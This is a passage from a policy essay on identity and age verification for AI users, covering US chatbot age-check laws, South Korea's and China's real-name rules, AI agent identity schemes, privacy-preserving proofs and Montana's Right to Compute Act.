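No higher court will resolve these points in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with families in other states. In November 2025 Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it had announced that it would estimate users' ages with its own model and outside tools such as Persona, which also checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic. This is roughly the rule the GUARD Act would impose, but because the company acted privately, an adult whom the check wrongly excludes has no constitutional claim.

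### Losing free speech without being silenced

In *Garcia*, a company invoked the listeners' right. The philosopher Étienne Brown defends the right on moral grounds in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He imagines one government that bans chatbots unless they meet safety benchmarks, and another that bans them unless their makers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased. Neither government restricts what people may ask a chatbot. Brown argues that both may still interfere with users' freedom of expression, because that freedom includes seeking and receiving information.

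Brown doubts that chatbots themselves have moral rights, since they may not be conscious. He is also unsure whether companies express anything by training a model, because users may not take a refusal as a message. That leaves the users' right to information. Brown draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases this right on each citizen's interest in being well informed and in having well-informed neighbours. One could conclude from this that the state should leave chatbots alone, or equally that it has a duty to make them balanced or safe.

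This difficulty applies to rules about what chatbots say, but hardly to age checks on adults. A rule requiring balanced answers might leave voters better informed, but making a forty-year-old upload a driving licence does not improve the answers she gets. A state defending the check therefore has to rely on the protection of children, and cannot claim to serve the adult's own right to information. Brown's examples also understate the effect of an age check, which stops people from asking questions as well as from receiving answers.

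### Should adults have to prove their age?

Supporters of the checks point first to children who have died. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Parents of other children were in the room when the Judiciary Committee voted, and Hawley told his colleagues, "This has got to stop." Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* cites the American Psychological Association's concern that chatbots built to foster emotional relationships may harm children's development. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, accuses them of targeting children with "predatory companion chatbots".

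This evidence justifies keeping children away from some products, but it does not by itself show why adults must prove their age. Adults would have to do so because a company cannot reliably exclude children without finding out which users are adults. A law that applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor gives the company a reason not to ask. McQue also reports that technology companies are trying to write the new state rules to exempt some of their key products. The sponsors' strongest argument is that a duty to check everyone removes the incentive not to ask.

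*The case for treating adults as adults*, by FIRE, the free-speech group that criticised *Paxton*, argues that every prompt reflects a user's expressive choice, and that adults are neither immune to AI's influence nor helpless before it. FIRE was writing about lawsuits by distressed adult users, and it mainly worried that companies would treat every customer as if they were on suicide watch. The argument also applies to age checks that treat every adult as a possible child, but it is weaker there because an adult who passes the check receives the same uncensored conversation as before.

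The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to the check itself. EFF's *Tell Congress* warned that the GUARD Act could cover nearly every public chatbot, from customer service tools to search assistants, and would require ID or biometric data before people could ask questions online. That was a fair description of the original text, but the committee has since limited the check to AI companions. EFF also objected that the bill would shut out adults who cannot prove they are over 18, and that objection still applies. York and Lalwani (2026) argue in *When No ID Means No Internet* that the usual view of age checks, as a small loss of privacy in exchange for child safety, overlooks these adults, who lose access altogether.

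The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes age verification on similar grounds. Its analyst Jennifer Huddleston argues that a website can identify minors only by verifying everyone, so a law written for children also requires adults to identify themselves. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She considers age verification an ineffective idea that legislators have carried over from social media. Parental controls would spare adults from age checks, but they do little for a child whose parents do not know the chatbot exists.

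The case for an age check is therefore good for apps made solely for simulated intimacy, where many of the harms arise and few adults who stay away lose anything else. It is poor for general-purpose chatbots, because adults would have to pass the same check to get help with taxes, medicine or politics. Georgia's approach, which checks age before a particular feature, reflects this difference better than the GUARD Act, which defines companions broadly.

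The GUARD Act would let a company accept confirmation of adulthood from an app store or a phone's operating system, which need not reveal the user's name to the chatbot company. This would reduce the loss of anonymity, but the app store or phone maker must have seen a verified ID, so this option would not help a pensioner whose driving licence has lapsed. She would depend on the bill's open-ended permission for other methods, such as estimating age from a face, and a company worried about penalties might not offer them. Requiring companies to offer at least one method that needs no document, with a human review for anyone the software misjudges, would answer much of EFF's remaining objection without letting children in.

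## Real-name rules and anonymous use in South Korea and China

An age check establishes only a person's age, but South Korea and China have made ordinary adults identify themselves before they could post on a website or open certain accounts. South Korea's rule lasted five years, long enough for researchers to measure its effects, until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012. China has applied its real-name rules to generative AI and is now adding an identity system for AI agents. The system's builders want it to hide each owner's name from the websites the agent deals with.

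### South Korea's rule for large websites

The Korean rule followed several cases around 2005 in which anonymous posters exposed and abused people online. In the best-known case, a passenger photographed a woman who refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, and strangers identified her within days. Legislators responded in January 2007 by requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post.

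The court's ruling, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2012), describes how the system worked. The identity check first applied to portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government extended it to every site with at least 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Sites could check people in person or by fax, but most relied on credit-rating agencies, which matched a poster's name to a resident registration number, the national identity number. Other users still saw only a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, so the record could be kept indefinitely if the post stayed up.

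For most Koreans, the real-name rule was a register in Mill's sense, since nobody judged what they wanted to write. But foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post.

### Did abuse fall?

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), measured the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words on a large portal's political board, where people wrote under nicknames. The share fell from 5.16 per cent in the 60 days before the real-name law took effect to 3.71 per cent in the 60 days after. Over the same months of 2006, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 per cent. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed, as one would expect if the loss of anonymity had caused the drop on the portal.

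The gain looks smaller over a longer period. In the six months after the law, the number of portal posts with swear words rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month. Their share of all posts fell only because people were posting more than twice as much in the run-up to a presidential election. Cho and Kim also followed 199 people who had sworn in the month before the law. About 32 per cent swore again in the month after it, compared with 30 per cent of a similar group in 2006, so the law apparently did little to stop people who already swore.

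A later study found more abuse on sites that checked identity. By April 2012 the South Korean government had announced that it would repeal the rule, and some news sites had stopped enforcing it. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during that month's election campaign. On sites that still verified identity, 18.1 per cent of comments were abusive, against 11.5 per cent on the others. The sites were not a random sample, and those that kept the check may have had angrier readers, but the gap held for both occasional and frequent commenters.

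Cho and Kwon also found that people who logged in with a social media account, which let readers click through to their profile, wrote fewer abusive comments than those who did not (10.7 against 17.0 per cent). People may be more careful about what they write when acquaintances can see it than when their identity is only recorded in a database.

The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 per cent, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Poynter (2012). Overall, the evidence suggests a modest early improvement on one kind of site, but no lasting improvement.

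### The theft and the ruling

In July 2011 hackers stole the names, mobile numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites, Nate and Cyworld. Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011) reports that the following month the government went ahead with plans to abolish the real-name rule. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites had verified identity at sign-up before 2007, so the rule was not solely to blame for the size of the theft. But it obliged sites to keep records that they might otherwise have deleted.

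South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule on 23 August 2012, without mentioning the theft. The challengers were a news company and three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. They argued that the rule was prior censorship. The court disagreed because the rule did not depend on what people wrote, and instead asked whether it was proportionate.

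The judges accepted that the aim was legitimate and that identification might make people more careful, but they objected that milder measures would work as well. The police could usually trace an offender through an IP address, and sites could remove or block illegal posts. A determined offender could also evade the rule by using someone else's name and registration number. In the court's view, the rule put investigators' convenience first and treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers".

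The court found that the rule had little benefit to weigh against this. The regulator's own research did not show a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, and users had moved to foreign sites and to social networks that the rule did not cover. Meanwhile, people unsure what the law prohibited would probably keep quiet, and stored records could leak or the police could use them in unrelated inquiries.

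A minor point in the court's ruling, about people who only read message boards, may matter most for AI. The law's wording covered everyone who used a message board, including readers, although the regulator had applied it only to people who posted. The court said there was no need to identify readers, because reading does not violate anyone's rights. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness is much closer to a reader than to a poster, because the answer reaches nobody else. The comparison does not apply to someone who tells a coding agent to break into a network.

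In the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against a law that made news sites verify people who posted about parties or candidates. But in 2022 it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

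### The case for anonymity

The Korean judges also thought anonymity was valuable in itself. They wrote that it lets people without power criticise the majority and keeps a writer's class, age or sex from affecting how others receive an opinion.

The US Supreme Court had reached a similar view in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had written and handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio, signing some of them only as concerned parents and taxpayers. Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Court ruled for her, seven to two. Justice John Paul Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority" and reasoned that a state can punish fraud and libel directly without requiring a name on every leaflet. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier because nobody has to answer for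 it.

McIntyre wanted to hide her name from the public, whereas an AI user who passes an identity check reveals it only to a company. *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to the user's situation. An Ohio village required anyone promoting a cause door to door to get a permit from the mayor's office first. The permit was free and the office issued it routinely, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down by eight votes to one, partly because applicants had to give up their anonymity to the office. American law therefore recognises that having to give officials one's name can burden speech, although *Paxton* allows that burden when a state is keeping children from sexual material.

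In a 2015 report on encryption and anonymity, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that people in all countries need privacy to form opinions, including by searching and browsing, as well as to express them. He recommended that states stop requiring identification to use online services or buy a SIM card, but accepted that courts could order disclosure in individual cases. His recommendations do not bind governments.

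This argument is strongest for people who risk retaliation, such as a worker asking how to report an employer or a woman planning to leave a violent husband, and weak for someone converting a recipe. But a rule that identifies everyone covers both, and an exemption for people at risk would require them to explain to someone why they are afraid.

### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

The best-known studies of whether surveillance discourages people from reading look at the period around June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by nearly 30 per cent after the leaks, while comparison groups of articles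 on less sensitive subjects showed no such fall.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries, after asking people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble. In the United States, searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention fell by about two points on Google's 100-point popularity index.

Both studies relied on totals, so neither could show who stopped searching or why. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, may have pushed interest in terrorism unusually high, which would exaggerate the later fall on Wikipedia. People may also worry less about a company that checks a passport than about the secret monitoring by a spy agency that the leaks described.

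South Korea is a closer comparison because the rule there was an identity check. On the portal that Cho and Kim studied, average daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the three weeks after the law, while in the same weeks of 2006 they had risen slightly. But about as many people took part as before, and posting grew a great deal over six months. Posts on the newspaper forum did not fall. These figures suggest that people may adapt quickly to an identity check when they are posting political opinions. They do not show whether people would keep asking a chatbot embarrassing or risky questions, because researchers cannot count the private questions that people decide not to ask.

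### Verified accounts for Chinese AI

*Real Names and Responsible Speech* found that South Korea and China gave similar reasons for their real-name rules, including deterring fraud, slander and rumour. China's rules go much further, and no Chinese court has struck them down. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, bars companies from providing internet access, phone lines, messaging or publishing services to anyone who will not give their real identity.

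Two later sets of Chinese rules apply real-name registration to AI. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates text, images, sound or video, took effect in January 2023. Article 9 requires providers to verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number or a national identity service, and bars them from letting unverified users publish anything. The Interim Measures on generative AI services followed that August. An earlier draft had expressly required users to supply their real identities, but the final text requires only a service agreement with registered users. The change made little practical difference, because the older rules still apply. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must act, for example by restricting or closing the account, keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

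In practice, a phone number is usually enough to satisfy China's real-name rules, because phone companies there must check a customer's identity before selling a SIM card. A chatbot company may therefore never see an identity card, but the police can match the number to a person.

China's Ministry of Public Security runs a national network identity service that is meant to give users more privacy. A user proves their identity to the ministry once and can then log in to other services without giving them a name or identity number. The ministry calls this being "real-name" without displaying the name. *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), the ministry's review of the first year, published on a Hangzhou news site, reports that 40 million people had claimed a digital identity and the service had carried out 280 million verifications by July 2026. More than 530 apps and websites had joined, including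 WeChat, Taobao and Douyin.

The service is free and officially voluntary, and 40 million is a small share of China's more than one billion internet users. It protects people against companies selling or losing their details, but not against the ministry, which knows who everyone is and could see where they log in.

### AI agents with hidden owners

In 2026 China began to extend verified identity to AI agents, programs that act for their owners, for example by placing orders or using other services. A national standard gives agents digital identities (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). By late July officials had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes (华声在线, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). A state research institute has opened trial identity centres for agents in Beijing and Xiamen. One of its directors said people need to know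 whom an agent represents and who is responsible when something goes wrong (Xinhua, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, 2026).

A separate scheme is meant to answer those questions without making the owner's name public. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the organisations that built it, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so their account covers its design but not its performance in use.

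An owner passes a face check with the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under China's economic planning agency. The owner registers each agent with the Center, which issues a digital certificate stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents proof of this certificate, and the service keeps a copy.

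Neither agency can identify an agent's owner alone. The ministry knows which person the reference number belongs to, and the Center knows which agents are linked to that number. To trace an agent, a legal authority must obtain the number from the Center and then have the ministry match it to a name.

The design gives owners useful protection against private parties. A shop that deals with the agent has no name to sell or lose, and a thief who broke into one agency would get only half of a record. But a person defrauded by an agent cannot find out whom to sue without going through the authorities. The scheme also may not hide the owner from the company whose model runs the agent, since that company may hold an account tied to a phone number.

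He, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the protection against the state is weak. Officials can lawfully compel both agencies, and no technical safeguard prevents an improper request. The authorities do not notify the person they identify, and no outside body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse. The Center can see all of one person's agents together, and at the government's request it can block them all without knowing who the person is. The builders have not settled what appeal that person would have.

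The separation is even weaker in a police investigation. The ministry that holds the names also runs the police, so investigators would need only the Center's half of the data from outside.

The paper proposes that schemes of this kind make sense where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does and where courts genuinely constrain the authority that can reveal names. If courts do not, it advises "do not deploy escrow here", meaning that no secret should be held in reserve for the authorities. The paper leaves open whether China meets these conditions. It is hard to see how China could, because its courts answer to the Communist Party. The same design would be much easier to defend in a country with independent judges.

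Registering an agent is voluntary under current law. But services can refuse unregistered agents, and as more of them do, it will become less practical not to register.

### Stored documents as a target

With the national identity service, companies don't have to store identity documents. Most identity checks elsewhere still leave scans in storage, often at an outside firm like the one OpenAI and Anthropic use. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) reports that a dark-web service was offering 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences in September 2026. Investigators reportedly traced them to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that mainly checks customers' ages in shops. The company acknowledged that an intruder may have copied customer data from its cloud storage.

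No one has linked that breach to online age checks, but a breach involving the chat platform Discord did come from one. Hackers took about 70,000 identity documents from a contractor. Users had submitted them to appeal after software wrongly judged that they might be minors. An AI company that asks only flagged users for a passport would expose users its software had misjudged to the same risk.

People cannot replace their face or date of birth the way they can replace a stolen password. This is a good argument for deleting documents as soon as the check is over, but a weaker one against checking at all. Georgia's chatbot law normally requires deletion within 24 hours, while South Korea's law required sites to keep the records.

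### Proving eligibility without a name

Cryptography can remove much of this danger by letting people prove a fact without showing the document behind it. A passport office, for example, could put a digitally signed statement of a woman's date of birth on her phone. When a chatbot service needs to check that she is an adult, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a valid signed statement with a date at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or her name. A well-designed system makes a new proof each time, so that two companies cannot compare records and discover that they share a customer. It also prevents the passport office from learning where she used the statement.

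Such a system can also let a company ban people without knowing who they are. The phone generates a different code for each company and reuses that code on every visit. Someone banned from a chatbot could not simply open another account, and no agency would hold a list connecting the code to a name.

The European Union has built an age-checking app on this principle. Kolas objects that users must still prove their identity to set it up, so their documents may still be stored earlier in the process. The security consultant Paul Moore claimed to have hacked a public version in under two minutes. Some limits would remain even if the app worked perfectly.

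The proof needs a document to start from, so it doesn't help someone without valid identification. It shows that an eligible person's phone took part, not who is typing, so an adult could lend the phone to a child. It can establish age or nationality but not intention.

Mill's register worked because the person could be found after a crime, which complete anonymity also prevents. He, Shan and colleagues discuss a compromise in which several bodies each hold part of a cryptographic key, and a name becomes readable only if enough of them agree. Unlike the Chinese system, this would make it mathematically impossible for one official acting alone to reveal a name. They concede that it would protect better against abuse than the system they built. But managing keys nationally would be difficult, and the government would probably choose the key holders. The compromise suits a tool for writing exploits,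 where investigators may need to find a culprit. For an ordinary chatbot, a proof with no name behind it would usually be enough, because the company can still refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

Even an anonymous proof leaves the user's conversations on the company's servers. Someone who mentions her employer, her street and a rare illness has identified herself, even if her phone did not transmit her identity.

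If people could prove their eligibility painlessly, unfair conditions would also be easier to impose. If a credential that allowed this had existed in June 2026, Americans could have passed the nationality test for Fable 5 without losing any privacy, but the test would have been just as unfair to foreigners.

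## Right-to-compute laws and the claim to AI access

In April 2025 Montana became the first US state to treat computing as a right that its government may restrict only for compelling reasons. Supporters of "right to compute" laws want to stop states from requiring permission to use AI, and a state law can hold officials to a stricter standard than the federal courts do. Others make the more ambitious claim that society owes everyone access to AI. The two claims lead to different conclusions about identity checks.

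### What Montana enacted

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) begins with a finding that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression imply "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools". The expression argument is a version of the one about speaking and learning through AI. The simpler property argument is that someone who has bought a computer should be free to run what they like on it.

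Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group that favours light regulation of technology, argues in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) that the Act only affirmed a right people already had. He regards a computer, like an abacus or a slide rule, as an amplifier of human thought. But judges, not legislators, ultimately decide what Montana's constitution means. Ownership alone is also weak support for a right to unlicensed use, since states license the use of privately owned cars and guns. The property argument is strongest when the owner's use affects nobody else, which is true of most things people do with a home computer.

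Under the Act's main test, a restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is strict scrutiny, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains, so the government bears the burden of proof. An interest counts as compelling only if it is "of the highest order" and cannot be achieved by less restrictive means.

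A badly drafted clause could weaken the test. The Act applies the test to government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". Those words could describe every restriction or limit the test to restrictions serious enough to infringe a right. On the second reading, the state could argue that a quick identity check does not infringe any right, much as the Fourth Circuit's majority reasoned about Maryland's handgun licence. The legislature's findings support the first reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions".

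The definitions are broad. "Computational resources" are any tools, digital or analog, that help people process, store or use information, which read literally includes filing cabinets. They expressly include software, platforms, services and machine learning. "Government actions" include any "condition, test, permit, or administrative practice", so an identity check would qualify if it restricted the normal use of a resource "by its owner or invitees". Someone running an open-weight model on her own laptop is plainly an owner, but a Claude subscriber does not own Anthropic's servers. She would have to persuade a court that she is an invitee, which in property law means someone the owner invites onto the premises.

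The Act gives four examples of compelling interests, but the list is not exhaustive. The state may address fraud and deception, protect people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and prevent nuisances from data centre buildings. It may also require a risk policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, as the Act itself does.

That duty falls on anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to run a facility such as a power plant or waterworks. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, drawing on a recognised standard. The original bill would also have required operators to be able to switch the AI off and return control to people, but legislators removed that requirement. They also exempted cybersecurity tools and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content. The Act sets no penalty for operators who write no policy, and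 it imposes no duties on ordinary users.

### Putting an ID rule to the test

If Montana required government ID to rent computing power or run an AI model at home, so that police could trace fraudsters and hackers, the outcome of a legal challenge would depend partly on who made the rule. If a city or state agency did, the Act would apply directly. If the legislature did, its lawyers would argue that one legislature cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute, and that a newer, more specific law normally prevails over an older one. The user would then have to rely on the state constitution, citing the 2025 findings in support. This is a serious gap, because the Act was meant to guard against future legislation.

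If the Act did apply, the state would have little trouble naming a compelling interest. The Act lists fraud, and a judge would surely accept the prevention of serious hacking. Proving necessity would be harder, because the state would need evidence that people who rent computing power anonymously commit these crimes, and that checking their ID would deter them or help catch them. South Korea's real-name rule would probably have failed this test, since the regulator's own research found hardly any fall in malicious comments.

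The state would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Most customers already pay by card, so the police can often trace them through payment records, and a company can close the account of anyone who launches an attack. The rule would cover a student who rents one processor for an hour to analyse survey data. It would probably fail as drafted, although a version limited to certain risky services might survive.

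The half of the rule covering home use would have almost no chance of working. Downloaded models pass through no checkpoint, so officials could find violators only by inspecting computers or internet traffic. Fraudsters would ignore the rule, so it would burden only the people who obeyed it.

The Supreme Court did not require Texas to prove that no milder method would protect children from pornography. Montana's test would require such proof for a local age check on chatbots, so the Act could protect Montanans more than the First Amendment does.

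### The first lawsuit is about a building

No court is known to have applied the Act yet. The first company to rely on it in court is challenging a zoning rule. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Missoula city council broadened its definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a "loophole". The old rule allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a building. CubCloud AI, a local company, used about 20 per cent of its building this way, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, so CubCloud can no longer expand.

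CubCloud sued on 4 November, represented by the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that litigates for limited government. Its lawyers argue that a blanket restriction cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution if it also covers a firm like CubCloud, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026). The city attorney said Missoula would defend the change. Its obvious defence is the Act's exception for preventing nuisances from data centres, but the city would have to explain why a firm whose computers fill a fifth of a building is a nuisance to its neighbours.

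The case could matter to AI users because a judge may have to decide what "demonstrably necessary" means. If Missoula can meet that standard with predictions of noise, a city that wanted ID checks for AI users might be able to meet it with predictions of misuse. Such checks would be much harder to defend if the judge requires proof of actual harm.

Even without a ruling, the Act has made officials cautious. Vanderby's *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation* (2026) reports that residents of Yellowstone County collected more than 7,000 signatures on a petition for a say over a proposed 5,000-acre data centre. The county commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do." Supporters promote these laws with stories about families and their home servers, but the legal uncertainty has so far helped data centre developers most.

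### Which states have followed

Montana's Senate passed the bill 50–0, but Olness and Dietrich's *2025 Capitol Tracker* records a House vote of 61–38, with only three Democrats in favour. Its sponsor, Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier won a law protecting Bitcoin miners. In August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted a *Right to Compute Act* that closely follows Montana's. The backers also include the Abundance Institute, Montana's Frontier Institute and other free-market groups in the states. NetChoice, the trade association that has challenged age-check laws in court, testified for New Hampshire's bill.

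These groups have had little success outside Montana. Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting individuals' computing at home. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), from a group that opposes state limits on local power, counted five right-to-compute bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia by late April 2026. Of these, it listed only New Hampshire's HB 1124 as actively moving.

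New Hampshire has considered the idea most fully. One proposal would have amended the state constitution so that people's access to computing resources "shall not be infringed", a phrase that echoes the Second Amendment. The amendment would have bound later legislatures too, but the House killed it in January 2026. The House then passed HB 1124, an ordinary bill similar to Montana's that added privacy as a third basis for the right. The Senate sent it to interim study in May, which ended its progress for the year. According to Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), opponents had filed 96 submissions on the bill and supporters 11, though people who respond to such consultations are rarely typical voters.

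The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* expressly covers any "permit requirement" that restricts the lawful use of computing. It would bind only local governments and state agencies, so the legislature could still pass a licensing law of its own. A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. Ohio's drafters copied Montana's reference to "ISO/IEC 4200", although the international standard for managing AI systems is ISO/IEC 42001.

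In his *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute told New Hampshire legislators that access to AI might "quietly become permissioned" through thresholds, licences and official discretion. He suggested adding a procedure for people who believe officials have violated the right. This would improve on Montana's Act, which creates the right but does not specify how to enforce it.

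Some of the campaign's warnings are overstated. Barkley writes that the British government requires identification before citizens can access the internet, but British law requires age checks on sites that carry pornography and some other harmful material, and most of the web remains open without them. His concern about official discretion is fairer, because vague permit rules have caused trouble in other fields.

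### Companies and federal officials

Montana's Act restricts only state and local government, so it would not help a user whom Anthropic asked for a passport or a security tester whom OpenAI turned down. To help them, a legislature would have to regulate the companies, which most right-to-compute campaigners would oppose.

The Act also cannot override federal law, since it is a state law. Montanans therefore lost access to Claude Fable 5 with everybody else in June 2026, and Commerce's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies in Montana too. So the Act gives no protection against the federal government, which has imposed the most severe restrictions on access to AI models so far. It would matter more if state agencies or city councils imposed licensing.

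### Checking only the largest customers

In *right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine a family whose home AI system is "too powerful to run without special approval". Most proposals for checks on buyers of computing power are not aimed at home systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have cloud companies vet customers who might train dangerous models. It cites two figures that could trigger closer scrutiny, a training run of 10²⁵ calculations and a computer cluster capable of 10²⁰ calculations a second, which could finish such a run in about 28 hours.

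Ordinary users' computing falls far below these figures. A top consumer graphics card performs roughly 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so it would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁵. A student who rented eight data centre processors for a week, each about ten times as fast as that card, would reach about one two-thousandth of the limit. If cloud companies checked customers only above these levels, the checks would not affect the family with the home server.

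A size threshold therefore answers the objection that licensing burdens innocent people, at least for now, but only because it leaves most misuse uncovered. Training a powerful model takes enormous computing power, but using a finished one takes very little, so a fraudster running an open-weight model on a single graphics card would be as free as the family. The check is useful against secret attempts to build a dangerous model but nearly useless against misuse of an existing one.

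The threshold could also fall. *Toward a Global Regime* predicts that better algorithms will make any fixed limit outdated and recommends that an expert panel revise it regularly. If developers became a thousand times more efficient, the equivalent limit would be 10²² calculations, and the student with eight rented processors would exceed it in just over two weeks. Barkley and Chinault have a similar worry about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They concede that its thresholds targeted only the largest developers but fear the precedent. A legislature could address this concern by setting a statutory floor below which no regulator may require a check.

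*Toward a Global Regime* also proposes building limits into the chips themselves. The property objection has more force here, because an owner's machine would be unable to do lawful work she had bought it for. Applying the limits only to data centre chips would remove most of the problem.

Under Montana's test, a rule for very large customers would be much easier to defend as narrowly tailored than a rule for everyone, but it would be difficult to show that the rule is necessary. Chinault wants governments to act on "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". That is sensible for common crimes such as fraud, where evidence accumulates, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, it could mean waiting for the first one. Montana's legislators noted in the Act's preamble that industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computing, so a judge could reasonably accept good test results showing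 a dangerous ability in place of a record of past disasters.

### The claim that people are owed AI

Right-to-compute laws would not help a person who cannot afford a computer or a subscription. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested something more generous in a 2024 interview. Everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. He called this "universal basic compute". In his 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence* he wrote that access to AI might eventually become "something we consider a fundamental human right". The essay argued for building far more computing capacity, which would benefit OpenAI. Altman did not explain who would be obliged to provide that access, and OpenAI itself chooses whom to serve.

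Scholars use the phrase "right to AI" to mean a say over AI rather than access to it. Rashid Mushkani and colleagues argue in *The Right to AI* (2025) that people should take part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. They borrow the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre, who claimed a "right to the city" for its inhabitants. The right to AI would belong equally to people who never use a chatbot but whose bank or employer uses one. It would not entitle anyone to an account, and citizens who had a say over AI might well vote to require identity checks.

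The debate about a right to internet access offers a closer parallel. The philosopher Merten Reglitz argued in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020) that people now need the internet to exercise their political freedoms effectively, and that access should therefore be free of arbitrary interference, and free of charge for those who cannot afford it. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet, had rejected such a right in 2012. He wrote that when people needed a horse to make a living, the right that mattered was the right to make a living rather than a right to a horse. Reglitz's side can fairly reply that someone who cannot earn a living without a horse has a claim to a horse or to something that works as well. The claim to AI is weaker as long as most people can manage without it.

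International law already contains a claim of this type in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Most countries have joined the treaty, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it. States must realise the treaty's rights progressively, as far as their resources allow, so nobody can use Article 15 to demand immediate access to a chatbot.

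The UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted the article in its General Comment No. 25 (2020) to mean that states must give everyone access, without discrimination, to the best available applications of science that are necessary for health. An AI system that detects cancer in scans fits that description far better than one that drafts letters. The committee also wanted states to require companies, especially large technology firms, to check how their work affects human rights. Article 15 can thus influence private companies through national law, whereas Montana's Act does not try to influence them.

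### Why registration troubles one claim more than the other

A body that owes people a benefit can usually ask who they are. Patients register with a doctor and pupils enrol in a school without feeling that this defeats their right to treatment or education. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which set out in 2025 to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils free AI tools, relies on schools that already know the pupils' names. Universal basic compute would need a way to stop people from collecting two shares. Cryptographers have designed anonymous codes that might do this without a list of names, but registering recipients would not contradict their right to a share.

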